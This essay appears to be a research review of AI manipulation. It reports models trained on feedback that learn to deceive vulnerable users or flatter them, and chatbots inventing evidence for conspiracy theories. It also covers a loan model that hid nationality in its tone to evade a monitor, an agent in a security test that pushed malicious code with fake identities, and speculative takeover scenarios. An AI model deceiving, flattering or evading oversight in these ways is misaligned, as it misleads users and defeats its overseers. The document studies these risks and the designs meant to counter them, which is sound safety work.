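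Intermediate definitions are possible. The philosopher Marcia Baron argues that a human manipulator must have an aim and be reckless about how they achieve it, but need not be aware of intending to manipulate. *DISARM-ing the Hidden Puppetmaster* (2026) defines AI manipulation as covertly steering someone towards an objective that is hidden from them. This definition requires an objective but not necessarily deliberation.

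A definition based on function answers the objection about accidents without requiring intent. It would count a behaviour as manipulative if the system does it regularly because bypassing people's judgement earned reward in the past. That would include the booking assistant's routine deception but not a single misleading message in training. This definition seems more useful than asking about intent when deciding whether a chatbot needs fixing. Intent matters more when deciding whom to blame, and the obvious candidates are the people who chose the reward. Carroll and colleagues stress that calling a system manipulative does not excuse its designers.

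Flattery is harder to classify as manipulation than deception about a booking, because people can often see it, as many users of the updated GPT-4o did. If someone recognises the influence and accepts it, Carroll and colleagues would call it persuasion. But *Strengthening the EU AI Act* warns against relying too heavily on covertness to identify manipulation, and people who know that a chatbot flatters them may still underestimate how much its praise affects their decisions.

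### Signs of planning

Some evidence suggests that this kind of training can also produce planning. Williams and colleagues let one of their therapy models write out its reasoning before it replied. This reasoning often expressed a willingness to manipulate or deceive vulnerable users, supposedly for their own good. In rare cases, the stated motives were openly harmful. If the written reasoning reflects how the model chose its replies, the model's behavior meets Carroll and colleagues' definition of intent.

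The model's written reasoning may instead justify replies that the model would have given anyway. The researchers had trained the model without written reasoning, so training had rewarded the harmful replies but never the plans. They call the result "motivated reasoning" because it justified whatever training had rewarded, sometimes by misreading what the user had told the model.

The settings also left little room for long-term plans. The model replied only once in the therapy and political conversations, and twice in the other two settings. With conversations of up to ten steps, training became unstable and the harmful behaviour did not get much worse. The behaviour therefore did not require planning over many messages, although the model could have planned within a single reply.

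Planning is a more plausible explanation in the study by El and Zou. They had models write out their reasoning before each message, then trained them on both the winning messages and the reasoning that preceded them. If a model's reasoning had led to a misleading pitch that won, training would have strengthened that reasoning too. Models that were also trained to predict the audience's thoughts won slightly more often on average, which suggests that some understanding of the audience may have helped.

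When a model is trained on people's reactions, its reward depends on how they respond to a reply, regardless of how the model produced it. A small model that happens to produce a flattering phrase can earn the same thumbs-up as a capable model that works out which lie a user will believe. Because the capable model has more ways to earn approval, feedback that teaches a weak model to flatter by trial and error could teach a stronger one to plan manipulation.

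## What harm can a persuader do without plans of its own?

A chatbot that has learned to flatter users from thumbs-up ratings may have no aim beyond the next reply. It can still do harm if a person uses it to carry out a plan, if its small effects on many people add up, or if it misleads the people who decide how to train and use AI.

### When people supply the plan

Daniel Kokotajlo, who writes forecasts about AI, explored the first of these possibilities in *Persuasion Tools* (Center on Long-Term Risk, 2020), an essay he labelled as speculation. The tools he describes include "analyzers" that test which messages work, "feeders" that choose what people read, chatbots, and "coaches" that read someone's conversation with a target and suggest what to say next. Kokotajlo thinks a chatbot too stupid to be good company might still make a good coach, since a human would do the talking.

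He imagines a tool finding that people of a certain type get flustered when asked to justify a prejudice against machine consciousness. If the tool then expresses sympathy and changes the subject, half of them accept an argument for machine rights the following week, compared with a tenth otherwise. The figures are invented, but a system with data on millions of conversations could plausibly find such a pattern without representing why it works. The system would have little causal understanding but would still be very useful to anyone trying to promote machine rights.

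Kokotajlo argued that persuasion tools needn't be perfect to matter. A coach that made requests 30% more likely to succeed would be valuable to any political or religious movement. Movements would use the tools to win converts and keep their members. Because some would have better tools than others, he expected fewer and stronger ideologies, a higher risk of war, and a decline in the ability to solve shared problems, including AI safety. He expected this decline to be gradual and fairly small. He gave a 5% chance that the problem was more important than AI alignment, which is the task of making AI systems pursue the goals people intend.

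In a later discussion of the essay, Kokotajlo described a scenario in which people make the plans and a persuasion tool convinces them of the goal. As a joke, some people program a tool to promote making as many paperclips as possible, and they try it on themselves. It works, and they keep using it to stay convinced while they plan and carry out the conquest of everyone else. He calls this very unrealistic, but he expects many people to use persuasion tools on themselves to become more faithful to a cause they already support.

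Developers have good reason to build these tools because advertisers, governments and campaigns will pay for persuasion, and models are comparatively easy to train for it. A conversation takes minutes, and the developer can ask the listener straight afterwards whether it changed their mind. Training a model to explain something correctly is harder because an expert has to check the explanation.

Political campaigns already divide the work between human planners and AI persuaders. CBS News' *Campaign texts, now powered by AI* (2026) describes firms that used chatbots to text with voters before the US midterm elections. The campaigns supplied speeches, press releases and other approved material, and the firms told the chatbots how to engage voters. One firm, Vector Political, trained its chatbots in deep canvassing, although that strategy did badly in the 2025 experiments by Hackenburg and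 colleagues. The chatbots didn't need to work out whom to contact or what the campaign stood for.

### Arguing for conspiracy theories

A plan to mislead people can be as simple as an instruction to a chatbot. *AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained* (Costello, Pelrine and colleagues, 2026) reports four experiments with 3,996 Americans. Each participant named a conspiracy theory they were unsure about and rated their belief in it from 0 to 100. A chatbot, randomly assigned to argue for or against the theory, then talked with the participant, who rated their belief again. An automatic fact-checker classified about nine in ten of the theories as false.

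| Chatbot | Change in belief after arguing for the theory (points) | Change in belief after arguing against it (points) |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o with its safeguards removed | +13.6 | −12.1 |
| Ordinary GPT-4o | +11.9 | −12.9 |
| Ordinary GPT-4o, told to use only accurate claims | +4.6 | −11.0 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | +23.2 | −17.1 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | +16.1 | −25.3 |
| Grok 4 | +20.9 | −18.5 |

GPT-4o's ordinary safeguards made almost no difference, and it argued for the theory in 97% of the conversations where it was instructed to. The three newer models in the table were allowed to invent evidence, and between 41% and 89% of their claims were false when they promoted conspiracy theories. GPT-5.2 was also allowed to invent evidence, but it usually argued against the theory regardless of its instructions, and it lowered belief by 14 points when told to raise it.

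Participants did not seem to notice that they were being misled. In the first experiment, they rated the chatbot's arguments as stronger when it promoted the theory, and their trust in AI rose more. Requiring accurate claims helped a lot, partly because GPT-4o then failed to promote the theory in 15% of conversations. But it could still mislead people by choosing suggestive facts and omitting their context, and a fact-checker who examined each statement separately would find little wrong.

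In the first experiment, a second conversation that rebutted the false claims lowered belief by 19.2 points, to below its starting level. But this correction came immediately, and most people misled outside an experiment would never get one. The participants had also picked theories they were unsure about, so the results don't show that a chatbot could convince a firm sceptic.

### Harm that nobody intends

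Chatbots can also change opinions when nobody has told them to persuade. *The AI's Poker Face* (2026) found that voice conversations with a language model shifted people's views even without that instruction. In *Just the Facts* (2026), an AI that was not told to persuade, but could offer relevant facts and counterarguments, reduced belief in conspiracy theories by 11.6 points. Its effect was not detectably different from that of an AI told to persuade. This influence was beneficial, but if training gave a popular chatbot a slight bias on some issue, the chatbot could push millions of people in the same direction without anyone having chosen that direction.

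There is less evidence that chatbots will entrench the views people already hold. In *AI Weakens, But Does Not Strengthen, Political Attitudes*, researchers instructed an AI either to strengthen or to weaken people's political views. The conversations made people less confident for up to 21 days, and there was no evidence that the AI could make them more confident. But this is a weak test of what years of agreement from a personal assistant would do, and some people have had much worse experiences with chatbots that agree with them.

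*Characterizing Delusional Spirals through Human-LLM Chat Logs* (Moore, Anthis and colleagues, 2026) studied such cases using 391,562 messages from the chat logs of 19 people who had reported psychological harm, many of them members of a support group. About half of the logs involved pseudoscientific theories, such as faster-than-light travel, and about half discussed whether the AI was conscious. One user, who believed that OpenAI was committing genocide against conscious AI systems, died by suicide while messaging the chatbot.

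The researchers used a language model to label the messages, and its labels matched human judgements 78% of the time in a sample. More than 70% of the chatbots' messages were sycophantic. In 37.5%, the chatbot told the user that they or their ideas had grand significance, and in 21.2% it misrepresented itself as sentient. When users expressed suicidal thoughts, the chatbot discouraged self-harm or suggested outside help in 56% of cases, but encouraged or facilitated self-harm in about 10%.

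After either side expressed romantic interest, the rest of the conversation was on average more than twice as long. Romance may have kept people talking, or people already absorbed in the conversation may have been more likely to turn romantic. The researchers looked for people who had come to harm, so the logs also can't be used to estimate how common delusional conversations are.

A harder problem is working out whether the chatbots influenced the users' delusions or only repeated them. In *The Dynamics of Delusion*, Mehta, Moore and colleagues (2026) fitted a statistical model to much the same set of logs. For each message, the model estimates the log-odds of endorsing a delusion, where the odds are the chance that it does divided by the chance that it doesn't:

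log-odds = baseline + β₁z₁ + β₂z₂

Here z₁ represents the other party's earlier delusional messages and z₂ the speaker's own. Each delusional message raises the relevant z, which then decays as the conversation continues. The βs measure how strongly each kind of influence affects the next message.

| Influence | Strength (β) | Half-life (turns of whoever is influenced) |
|---|---|---|
| User on chatbot | 5.68 | 0.46 |
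| Chatbot on user | 1.25 | 0.81 |
| Chatbot on itself | 1.25 | 2.52 |
| User on themselves | 1.01 | 2.40 |

The statistical model fitted the data much better when it allowed the chatbot to influence the user. A user's delusional message strongly affected the chatbot, but the effect faded quickly. The chatbot's own earlier messages did more to keep the delusion going. On average, they added 1.09 to the log-odds that its next message would endorse a delusion, enough to raise the chance for a typical chatbot from about 7% to 19%. Language models tend to continue a conversation the way it has been going, which would explain this result even if the chatbot had no plan to keep the user deluded.

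An experiment that deliberately exposed people to delusional chatbots would be unethical, so Mehta and colleagues had to rely on the order of events. They show that a chatbot's delusional messages help predict the user's later ones, but something missing from their statistical model, such as a worsening illness, could have affected both.

More capable models are not reliably safer or more dangerous in these situations. For *DelusionEval*, Moore, Mock and colleagues (2026) took 589 excerpts from the logs and had newer models write the chatbot's replies. GPT-4o showed delusional behaviour, such as endorsing a delusion or claiming to be conscious, in 50.3% of its replies. GPT-5.4 did so in 15.6%, which shows that developers can reduce the problem. But across all the models, none of size, release date or extended reasoning reliably predicted the results. GPT-5.4's rate was 2.6 percentage points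 lower when it had more time to reason, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

Conversation length mattered more. With 350 earlier messages added, failures to discourage self-harm in response to suicidal thoughts rose from 30.0% to 41.1%. A test that uses only short conversations would therefore make a model look safer than it is for the people who use it most.

### When people misjudge AI's work

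AI companies increasingly rely on AI to write code, analyse experiments and help test other models, and people have to decide whether to trust the results. A persuasive model can make these decisions worse even if nobody designed it to deceive.

Suppose a model writes 100 safety analyses, of which 20 are wrong. If reviewers approve 90% of the sound analyses and 30% of the wrong ones, they approve 72 sound and 6 wrong, so about 8% of the approved analyses are wrong. Now suppose a newer model is equally accurate but writes more convincingly, and reviewers approve 60% of its wrong analyses. Then about 14% of the approved analyses are wrong. If the company trains its next model on the approved analyses, that model learns from more mistakes that reviewers found convincing. If managers use them to decide whether a product is safe, one mistake could affect all of the product's users.

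There is little direct evidence of this happening inside AI companies. The evidence that training can make wrong answers more convincing is disputed, and the people in the conspiracy experiments were not experts checking work in their own field. Reviewers can run code, repeat an experiment or ask a colleague, but these checks help less with questions that have no quick test, such as whether a model would behave well in a situation that hasn't arisen yet. Costello and colleagues warn that misleading people with true statements could also undermine human oversight of AI, because a reviewer might find no false statement to object to.

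A shallow persuader can therefore mislead reviewers, but only a system with some representation of its own interests could do so to gain power or avoid being changed. Without one, its errors would probably not favour any one conclusion consistently, unless its training did. If reviewers preferred reassuring results, for example, it would learn to provide them.

### Why the harm may be modest

The best evidence that these fears are exaggerated is a field experiment by Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026), *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*. They randomly assigned 3,160 people to three groups. The first used a chatbot that covertly argued against their view on an economic policy whenever the subject came up. The second used an ordinary chatbot. The third also used an ordinary chatbot, then had one openly persuasive conversation.

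Eight weeks of covert persuasion shifted opinion by the equivalent of 1 percentage point, whereas the single open conversation shifted it by 21. A likely reason is that the open conversation guaranteed a sustained argument about the policy, while the covert chatbot had to wait for a chance to bring it up. Velez and colleagues conclude that survey experiments probably overstate the danger to democracy, because chatbots can't force people to sit through an argument. Even the open conversation may have had little lasting effect, since most of the persuasion Hackenburg and colleagues measured in their experiments wore off within months.

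If 100 million people used such a chatbot, one percentage point would be a million people, enough to decide a close vote. An economic policy is also a hard subject for covert persuasion because most people rarely bring it up. Someone who talks to a chatbot every night about their health, or about a theory they believe will change physics, gives it far more opportunities to persuade them.

Most persuaders don't have a popular chatbot, so they must first find an audience. Simon (2026), in *AI is a worryingly-good persuader. But don't panic, yet*, says that getting people's attention is harder than being persuasive. Vector Political's 3 million texts led to about 35,000 conversations, or roughly one for every 86 texts. If each text had gone to a different person and each conversation had moved someone by 10 points, the average effect on everyone contacted would have been about 0.12 points.

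*A Framework to Assess the Persuasion Risks Large Language Model Chatbots Pose* (Chen, Kalla and colleagues, 2025) accounts for the difficulty of reaching people. According to Simon, the paper estimates that AI costs $48 to $75 per voter persuaded, compared with $100 for traditional methods. That saving is useful to a campaign, but much smaller than the low cost of generating text might suggest.

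Evidence from real campaigns is consistent with small effects. In *Where is all the AI persuasion?*, Tadepalli (2026) argues that strong experimental results have not carried over to the real world. CNA's *Why AI ads and foreign meddling did not seem to sway the US midterm elections* (2026) describes three China-linked networks of accounts whose posts mostly reached other accounts in their own circles. Campaigns spent over $187 million promoting AI-generated adverts, and two of the Democrats they attacked won anyway. But those candidates might have won by more without the adverts, and a fake video is a different kind of persuasion from a conversation. Some covert campaigns may also have gone undetected.

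Competition between persuaders could limit the harm further. In their last experiment, Costello and colleagues asked people to write a social media post about their conspiracy theory before and after talking to a chatbot. When the chatbot argued against the theory, the share willing to post in support of it fell by 24 percentage points. When the chatbot argued for the theory, the share rose by at most 9 points, an increase that could have been due to chance. People seem more cautious about what they say in public than about what they believe, which would give accurate chatbots an advantage when competing with inaccurate ones. This advantage might disappear if one side had much better tools or controlled the platform, and Kokotajlo expects access to be unequal.

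One reply to Kokotajlo is that AI is not really the issue, because some values have always spread more easily than others, and any large change in how people communicate affects which ones do. On this view, people should ask which values will win under the new conditions and whether they would be happy with them. On the same view, the results would probably be less strange than a cult of paperclips, because people promoting absurd values would lose to people promoting more appealing ones.

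Kokotajlo agrees that the contest is between ideologies, but answers that technology may change faster than ideas can adapt, and that whoever controls the technology will have an advantage. He seems right about what to watch. Still, his reply gives little reason to expect less harm, since a cruel ideology can be very appealing. It also suggests that controlling who can use persuasion tools, and for what, may matter as much as how the tools work.

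### What a shallow persuader probably cannot do

The theory of what an agent must know suggests that a shallow persuader would probably fail at a long campaign to influence a particular person. It would also struggle to invent a strategy for unfamiliar conditions, or to recover if the target saw through its first approach. Researchers have not tested these limits directly in long campaigns.

The first limit is weaker when many people respond in the same way. Kokotajlo's imagined tool carries out a week-long sequence, which it could learn by trial and error if it had millions of similar targets. Such a system might be good at recruiting receptive people but unable to recruit a specific person chosen in advance.

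*Slightly-Super Persuasion Will Do*, a post on LessWrong, argues that an AI only slightly more persuasive than humans could take over a country. It would choose ambitious people as its proxies, help them gain power and give more support to those who made progress. The post's reasoning is that Lenin and Hitler came to power with human abilities, so a cleverer system should be able to help someone do the same. The post also suggests that the leaders of AI companies would be easy to persuade because they already expect good things from AI. A persuaded leader could give the system access to software and users worldwide.

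Most of this requires an AI that seeks power, recognises a political opportunity and can wait years for it. Trying many proxies and keeping the successful ones resembles trial and error, but an attempt to take over a country gives very little feedback before it succeeds or fails. So the argument is much stronger for the capable planner it assumes than for a shallow persuader.

The post's evidence that people are easy to manipulate comes mainly from delusional users, whose cases show that existing chatbots can powerfully influence some people. But in the chat logs, chatbots build on whatever the user brought to the conversation, such as a theory of physics or a romance. The logs don't show a chatbot leading people towards an outcome it had chosen. This influence can ruin lives, but it would be of little use for taking over a country, because it pushes different people in different directions.

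A reader of the post suggests a version that requires less of the AI, in which several talented people become attached to a likeable chatbot that isn't especially clever. Their shared attachment leads them to trust one another, and they plan and act on their own initiative to gain power for the chatbot, improve it or discredit its critics. The reader doubts that this is close to happening, because the people who currently fall in love with chatbots don't seem to be the young engineers and security experts such a group would need. This is only the reader's impression, and a chatbot designed to appeal to engineers might attract different people.

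Human partners could make up for the other weaknesses. A campaign manager can plan the next six months and change the strategy when the news changes, and a fraudster can take over the conversation when a target becomes suspicious. The chatbot would only have to handle the thousands of ordinary conversations, something shallow persuaders already do well.

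## Does removing planning or knowledge of people stop an AI system from manipulating?

Several proposed designs for safer AI remove something a capable manipulator seems to need, such as the ability to plan ahead, goals of its own or knowledge of people. A persuasive system with little causal understanding already lacks much of this, so these designs may not stop it from manipulating people. Simpler limits, such as shorter replies or checks on factual claims, restrict what the listener receives, however the system produced it.

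### Training that doesn't reward planning ahead

In ordinary reinforcement learning, a system learns to choose the action that maximises

reward now + expected later rewards

Because of the second term, the system learns to set things up for later. A chatbot might learn to befriend a customer for weeks because the friendship eventually leads to a sale. Myopic training drops this term, so each step is credited only with its own reward.

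A system trained this way could be too short-sighted to be useful. Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2025), in *MONA*, propose a replacement for the missing term. Their method, Myopic Optimization with Non-myopic Approval, maximises

reward now + overseer's approval

The overseer, either a person or a model of a person's judgement, estimates how useful the action will be for the rest of the task. This estimate must not depend on what happens next. The system can then learn to follow a long plan, but only through steps that look sensible to the overseer at the time.

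One of their experiments used invented loan applications. A version of Gemini 1.5 Flash, a small Google model, rewrote each application to remove the applicant's nationality, then accepted or rejected the loan after seeing only the rewritten text. A monitor penalised any mention of nationality in the rewrite. The researchers built the data so that the applicant's cash flow pointed to the right decision 70% of the time and nationality 100% of the time, so a model that still used nationality could get many more decisions right.

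With ordinary training, the model learned to convey an applicant's nationality through its tone. One applicant was a teacher who earned $61,468 a year and spent $61,113. When she was Welsh, which meant the right answer was to accept, the model's rewrite praised her low debts relative to her income. When she was English and otherwise identical, it warned that she had very little money to spare. The monitor found almost nothing to penalise, but the model's score fell sharply when the researchers swapped only the nationalities, so its decisions did depend on nationality.

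The model trained with MONA scored about as well as a model can without using nationality, and swapping nationalities did not affect it. Because training did not reward the rewriting step when a later decision was correct, it did not encourage the model to hide a signal in the text.

The result depends on keeping outcomes out of the approval. In another version, Farquhar and colleagues had a fixed copy of the model make the loan decision, then scored the result to calculate the approval. The system learned which wording swayed the fixed copy, so the slanted summaries came back. MONA's rule about outcomes would probably also exclude the small British chatbot's reward model, which learned from changes in listeners' opinions.

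It would not exclude a score based on whether a reply looks good to the person rating it. Farquhar and colleagues distinguish exploits that need at least two steps working together from exploits that need only one, and they say that MONA cannot solve the one-step kind. Their example is a chatbot that tells users what they already believe. They also prove that a system trained with MONA has no incentive to control later rewards but still has an incentive to influence the current approval, for instance by making a human rater think that an action will turn out well.

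Myopic training could even make flattery worse in some cases. Suppose someone shows a chatbot a flawed business plan, then rates the reply immediately and again after trying the plan. The ratings are invented.

| Reply | Rating now | Rating later | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Praise the plan | 0.9 | 0.2 | 1.1 |
| Point out the flaw | 0.6 | 0.7 | 1.3 |

Training on both the immediate and later ratings favours honesty, while training on only the immediate rating favours praise. The overseer's approval can make the latter favour honesty too, but only if it is more than 0.3 higher for the honest reply. An overseer who also misses the flaw would not give the honest reply that much more approval. Most chatbots never receive the later rating, so ordinary training often favours praise as well.

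One proposed remedy for flattery is to show raters a simulation of a reply's consequences before they score it. Farquhar and colleagues argue against this for very capable future systems, because feedback about consequences lets a system learn plans that its overseers don't understand. They would rather combine MONA with methods that help people judge individual steps, and they advise making each step no larger than people can evaluate accurately. In a chat, the natural step is a whole message, which can contain a lot of flattery and selective evidence. The theorem on agents that optimise one step also suggests that picking the best next message requires only a ranking of the options.

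Myopic training also removes only the reward for planning. A language model trained to predict one word at a time still writes coherent paragraphs, and a model that acquired a certain character elsewhere in its training might pursue long plans that MONA doesn't reward. The method prevents a system from learning brilliant strategies that its overseers fail to recognise. Farquhar and colleagues do not recommend it for current models, whose exploits they thought developers could still find and fix one by one.

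### A predictor without goals

Another approach is to build a system that has no stake in what its answers bring about. Bengio, Cohen and colleagues (2025), in *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks*, call their version a Scientist AI. It would explain the world without acting in it. One part would propose theories that might account for the data, and another would use them to estimate how likely an answer is to be true. The weight given to each theory is proportional to

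prior probability × probability of the data if the theory is true

Bengio and colleagues argue that hidden agendas are unlikely because a theory's prior probability halves with each extra bit needed to write it down. Ten extra bits of instructions for pursuing some goal would make a theory 1,024 times less probable to begin with, and would probably make its predictions worse too.

Ordinary language models learn to continue text that is full of attempts to persuade. A Scientist AI would treat such text as evidence about its source. Lu and Bengio (2026), in *AI Safety*, give the example of a company that says its product is safe. The training data would record that the company said this on a particular date, and the system would have to judge separately, from all the evidence, whether the product is safe.

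*Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* (Bengio, Richardson and colleagues, 2026), a more recent version of the proposal, adds a rule that training must never reward the system for what happens after people see its answers. The rule also covers the choice between saved versions of the system. It forbids training on users' thumbs-up ratings, which probably made GPT-4o more sycophantic.

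An explanation could still mislead people if it were selected for being convincing. People often accept an explanation because it is clear and fits what they already think, and a wrong explanation can have both qualities. If a developer generated many explanations and kept the ones users liked best, those would be more convincing than the rest, whether or not they were more accurate.

Bengio and colleagues answer that their training selects explanations for accuracy. A component called the Explainer proposes statements that bear on a question, and the predictor gives each one a probability. These probabilities feed into the final answer, and training penalises sets of probabilities that are inconsistent. For example, if the system gives a probability of 90% to "the trial was fair" and 90% to "the drug works, if the trial was fair", then to be consistent it must give at least 0.9 × 0.9 = 81%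 to "the drug works". An explanation that listed the first two statements and concluded that the drug probably fails would be inconsistent, even if it read well. In the 2025 version, users could also ask for more detail about any step.

This is a good answer to the worry that training would reward explanations for pleasing people, but a less complete answer to the worry that people will be misled. Probabilities can be consistent with each other and still be wrong, and a short explanation can leave out the one consideration that matters to a particular reader. Bengio and colleagues also accept that the system might have knowledge that never appears in its explanations. Their paper is mostly a specification. It describes what converting ordinary text into records of who said what must achieve, but does not supply a finished method.

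Their main safety result covers a different kind of harm. It states that

chance of a dangerous predictor ≤ C × R

Before training, some share of the possible predictors at each level of accuracy would be dangerous, and R is the largest such share. C is the most that training could multiply that share by. If, for illustration, R were one in a billion and C were 1,000, the chance of training producing a dangerous predictor would be at most one in a million. The argument for a small R is that the harms considered require many coordinated errors or very large ones, and few predictors would make the necessary errors by accident. The result excludes honest mistakes that come from too little data or computing power, so it would not cover a plausible but mistaken explanation that persuades a patient to stop taking a medicine.

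Even accurate predictions can influence people. Suppose a candidate has a 30% chance of winning if the published forecast is below 50%, and a 70% chance if it is higher. Forecasts of 30% and 70% would both be correct, so choosing between them would affect the election. The 2025 proposal suggests asking what would happen if nobody saw the forecast, and using another copy of the system to judge whether publishing it would do harm. The 2026 version leaves the choice to the surrounding software, which must follow explicit rules that people can inspect.

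The larger gap is that users could manipulate people with such a system. It would need to understand people very well to predict their behaviour. A campaign could show it 12 messages and ask which was most likely to change a certain voter's mind, and its honest answer would do the same job as the British chatbot's reward model, probably better. Bengio and colleagues treat misuse as a separate problem that requires technical safeguards, security and law. They propose using the Scientist AI itself as a guardrail that estimates the chance of harm and blocks risky outputs. But a health service planning a vaccination campaign might ask the same question about its own messages, so the guardrail would have to judge the purpose behind the request.

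### Systems that know little about people

If a system is useful to manipulators because it can predict people, developers could try to build systems that can't. In *Thoughts on Human Models* (2019), the AI safety researchers Kumar and Garrabrant argue that far more work should go into this. They imagine an AI system that designs a public transport network for a new city, and the design looks good to the people who check it. If the system has learned about transport but nothing about people, this is strong evidence that the design is good, because the system had no way to tailor it to the people checking it. If the system has also learned what people approve of, the design may look good partly because it was tailored to them. Kumar and Garrabrant compare this to a student who prepares for an exam by studying past papers, which makes a high mark weaker evidence that the student knows the subject.

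They also worry that a small mistake in building the system could turn it towards manipulation if it has an accurate model of people, which includes what people overlook and how they react. A faulty system that knew only about transport would at least not know whom to fool or how.

A stricter version would train a system only on science, engineering and mathematics, and use tools that inspect its internal workings to check that its reasoning stays within those subjects. Such a system could still be very valuable, for example in designing medicines. But it could not hold an ordinary conversation or help with research on making AI follow human values, and it might build another system that does model people. Avoiding knowledge of people also makes close supervision harder, because a system that learns from people's judgements of its reasoning will learn something about those people.

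Kumar and Garrabrant identify the main reason this approach might not stop a shallow persuader. When engineers find a flaw in a design, they reject it and adjust the system. After enough rounds, the remaining flaws tend to be ones they don't notice, even if no version of the system had any information about engineers. Kumar and Garrabrant consider this selection pressure weaker than the pressure inside a system that models people while it runs. That seems right when a team rebuilds a system a few dozen times, but it is less reassuring when a company compares replies across millions of users, because the system is then selected on people's reactions millions of times.

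To limit what a language model knows about people, a developer could leave books on psychology, sales and propaganda out of its training text. The developer could also try to remove such knowledge from a trained model, which researchers call unlearning. Work on both methods has concentrated on dangerous technical knowledge, such as how to make biological weapons. No published experiment seems to have tested whether a model trained without material on psychology persuades fewer people.

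The closest evidence comes from filtering the data used in later stages of training, and it is discouraging. Chang and colleagues removed every attempt to deceive from the arguments they used to train a small model, but the model still became much more likely to argue for conspiracy theories. Williams and colleagues filtered out harmful conversations, but their booking assistant learned a subtler way to mislead users. Neither study changed the text from which the model first learned language, so changing that text might still help.

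The benefit will probably be small, though, because persuasion is part of most writing, whereas detailed instructions for making a weapon appear in a limited number of specialised documents. A vaccine leaflet opens with the benefit, gives a number and then answers the most common worry. A scientific paper explains why its problem matters, presents the evidence and deals with objections. A model that learns to predict such texts will learn their order, emphasis and confident tone even if it never reads about psychology. Kumar and Garrabrant make a similar point about knowledge of people in general, noting that even abstract puzzles contain some information about whoever set them.

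In the political experiments, facts and evidence also worked better than strategies taken from psychology. A filter that removed sales manuals but kept encyclopedias would therefore leave in the most effective material. To remove that too, the developer would have to delete facts about housing or energy, and then the model couldn't help people learn about those topics.

Filtering might work better for specialist systems. Bengio and colleagues suggest that a safe general system could write all the training examples for a narrow one, so the narrow system would never see ordinary human text. The examples would cover a subject such as chemistry and leave out persuasion and hacking. The researchers warn that several narrow systems with different skills might work together if they had goals. People can also combine systems, as with the British chatbot and its separate scorer.

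### Limits on what the listener receives

The remaining safeguards restrict what a system can send, regardless of how it works. This makes them better suited to persuasive systems with little causal understanding, but they also affect everyone who uses the system for anything other than persuasion.

The simplest restriction is to make replies shorter and slower. When AI systems were held to the length and speed of expert human debaters, they were as persuasive as the debaters but no more so. Even at that level, a chatbot can talk to a million people at once. A limit on each message would also do little if the user could keep asking for more, so the limit would have to cover the whole conversation.

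Such a limit would make the system less useful to ordinary users. 54 words are too few to explain a tenancy agreement or write most computer programs, and waiting 95 seconds for each reply would add about 11 minutes to a conversation of seven turns. A developer could apply the limit only to political subjects, but would then need a reliable way to recognise them. The narrower limit also wouldn't protect someone whose chatbot tells them every night that they have overturned physics. Short messages may also be enough to get people to act, since a request to sign a petition fits in one sentence.

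Checking claims targets what a system says instead of how much it says, and requiring accuracy made GPT-4o much worse at promoting conspiracy theories. But a checker can't do much about true facts chosen to mislead, or about praise such as "your plan is brilliant", which can't be looked up. It will also make mistakes. If it wrongly flagged 5% of true claims, a conversation with 37 true claims would contain about two false alarms. People discussing recent discoveries or unusual but correct views would be affected most, because the checker would have the least evidence about their claims. Novelists would need an exemption, which propagandists could also claim.

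A chatbot could also decline to argue for one side of a disputed question. This would stop the most obvious misuse, in which a campaign tells the chatbot what to promote, but not influence that nobody asked for. A model can present both sides and still give better examples for one of them.

Refusing would also remove some useful persuasion. Students practise debating against chatbots, and a small charity may have no other help writing an appeal. A chatbot that never took sides also could not argue people out of conspiracy theories, unless its developer decided which questions were settled. That is reasonable for clear factual errors, but on many political questions the developer's decision would itself influence many people.

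All of these limits depend on whoever runs the system to apply them. A company can limit its own chatbot, but not a small open model that someone else downloads and combines with a reward model, as Hackenburg and colleagues did.

### What the designs were meant to prevent

| Design | What it removes | What it leaves |
|---|---|---|
| MONA | Reward for setting up a later gain | Reward for a single reply that wins approval |
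| Scientist AI | Reward for the effects of its answers | Knowledge of people, which users can exploit |
| Systems that don't model people | Knowledge of human weaknesses | Selection by people's reactions |
| Filtered training text | Explicit teaching about persuasion | Facts, and the rhetoric of ordinary writing |
| Shorter, slower replies | Volume | Choice of content, and simple requests to act |
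| Checks on claims | Many false statements | Selective facts and flattery |
| Declining to take sides | Persuasion on request | Influence that nobody requested |

The first three designs were mainly meant to address very capable systems that pursue goals of their own, so it would be unfair to judge them by whether they stop flattery. Bengio and colleagues describe an AI system that slowly gains someone's trust before it begins to manipulate them, or that wins over a dictator by offering technological advantages. Such a system would need goals of its own, and would have to choose its early messages for what they made possible later. Myopic training weakens the link between early messages and later rewards, and a Scientist AI is supposed to have no goals.

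This kind of manipulation has already occurred in a recent test by the UK AI Security Institute, which Lu and Bengio describe. The AI agent in the test had internet access and reduced safeguards. Its assigned target was simulated, but it found a real software project with a similar name and submitted malicious code to it. It created fake online identities to make the change seem to have independent support. It then sent the project's human maintainer misleading messages urging them to accept the code, and continued after someone identified the code as harmful.

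The fake identities were useful only because of what the agent did with them afterwards. Under MONA, the attack's success would not add to the agent's reward for creating one, and an overseer who understood that step would have no reason to approve of it. A Scientist AI used as a guardrail might have predicted the harm and blocked the submission. Either method could have failed, since an agent trained with MONA could still have learned the trick from human writing, and the guardrail could have misjudged the risk. But both address what made this behaviour dangerous, which was that the agent took a series of deceptive steps towards a goal.

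This defence is persuasive for the worst cases, which probably require planning. A design that makes such planning rare would be valuable even if it did nothing about sycophancy. The defence is weaker when a person supplies the plan. Developers would also still need to be careful about the feedback they train on. A chatbot trained with MONA on users' immediate ratings would have little incentive to spend months winning someone's trust, but it could still learn to praise their bad ideas.

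## Do safety tests and legal rules cover persuaders of this kind?

AI companies test their most capable models before release and often treat a poor result as reassuring. This reasoning is called an argument from inability. The company claims that some harm requires a certain ability. If the model fails tests of that ability, even when testers try hard to bring it out, the company concludes that the model cannot cause the harm.

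Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) relies on this reasoning. The company defines "critical capability levels", each meant to be the minimum capability a model would need to cause some severe harm, and considers the risk acceptable if a model reaches none of them. In its *Preparedness Framework* (2025), OpenAI says its models' "own limitations" made it confident in the past that they were safe to release. Under Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), the case that a model won't commit catastrophic sabotage can "rely heavily on capability limitations" while the risk is still only plausible.

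The argument works well when the harm requires the ability. An AI system that sabotages its developer's research for months has to notice when people are watching and hide what it is doing. Google DeepMind therefore checks whether a model can reason about how to achieve a goal ("instrumental reasoning") well enough to understand its situation and get round basic oversight. A model that can't would probably be caught.

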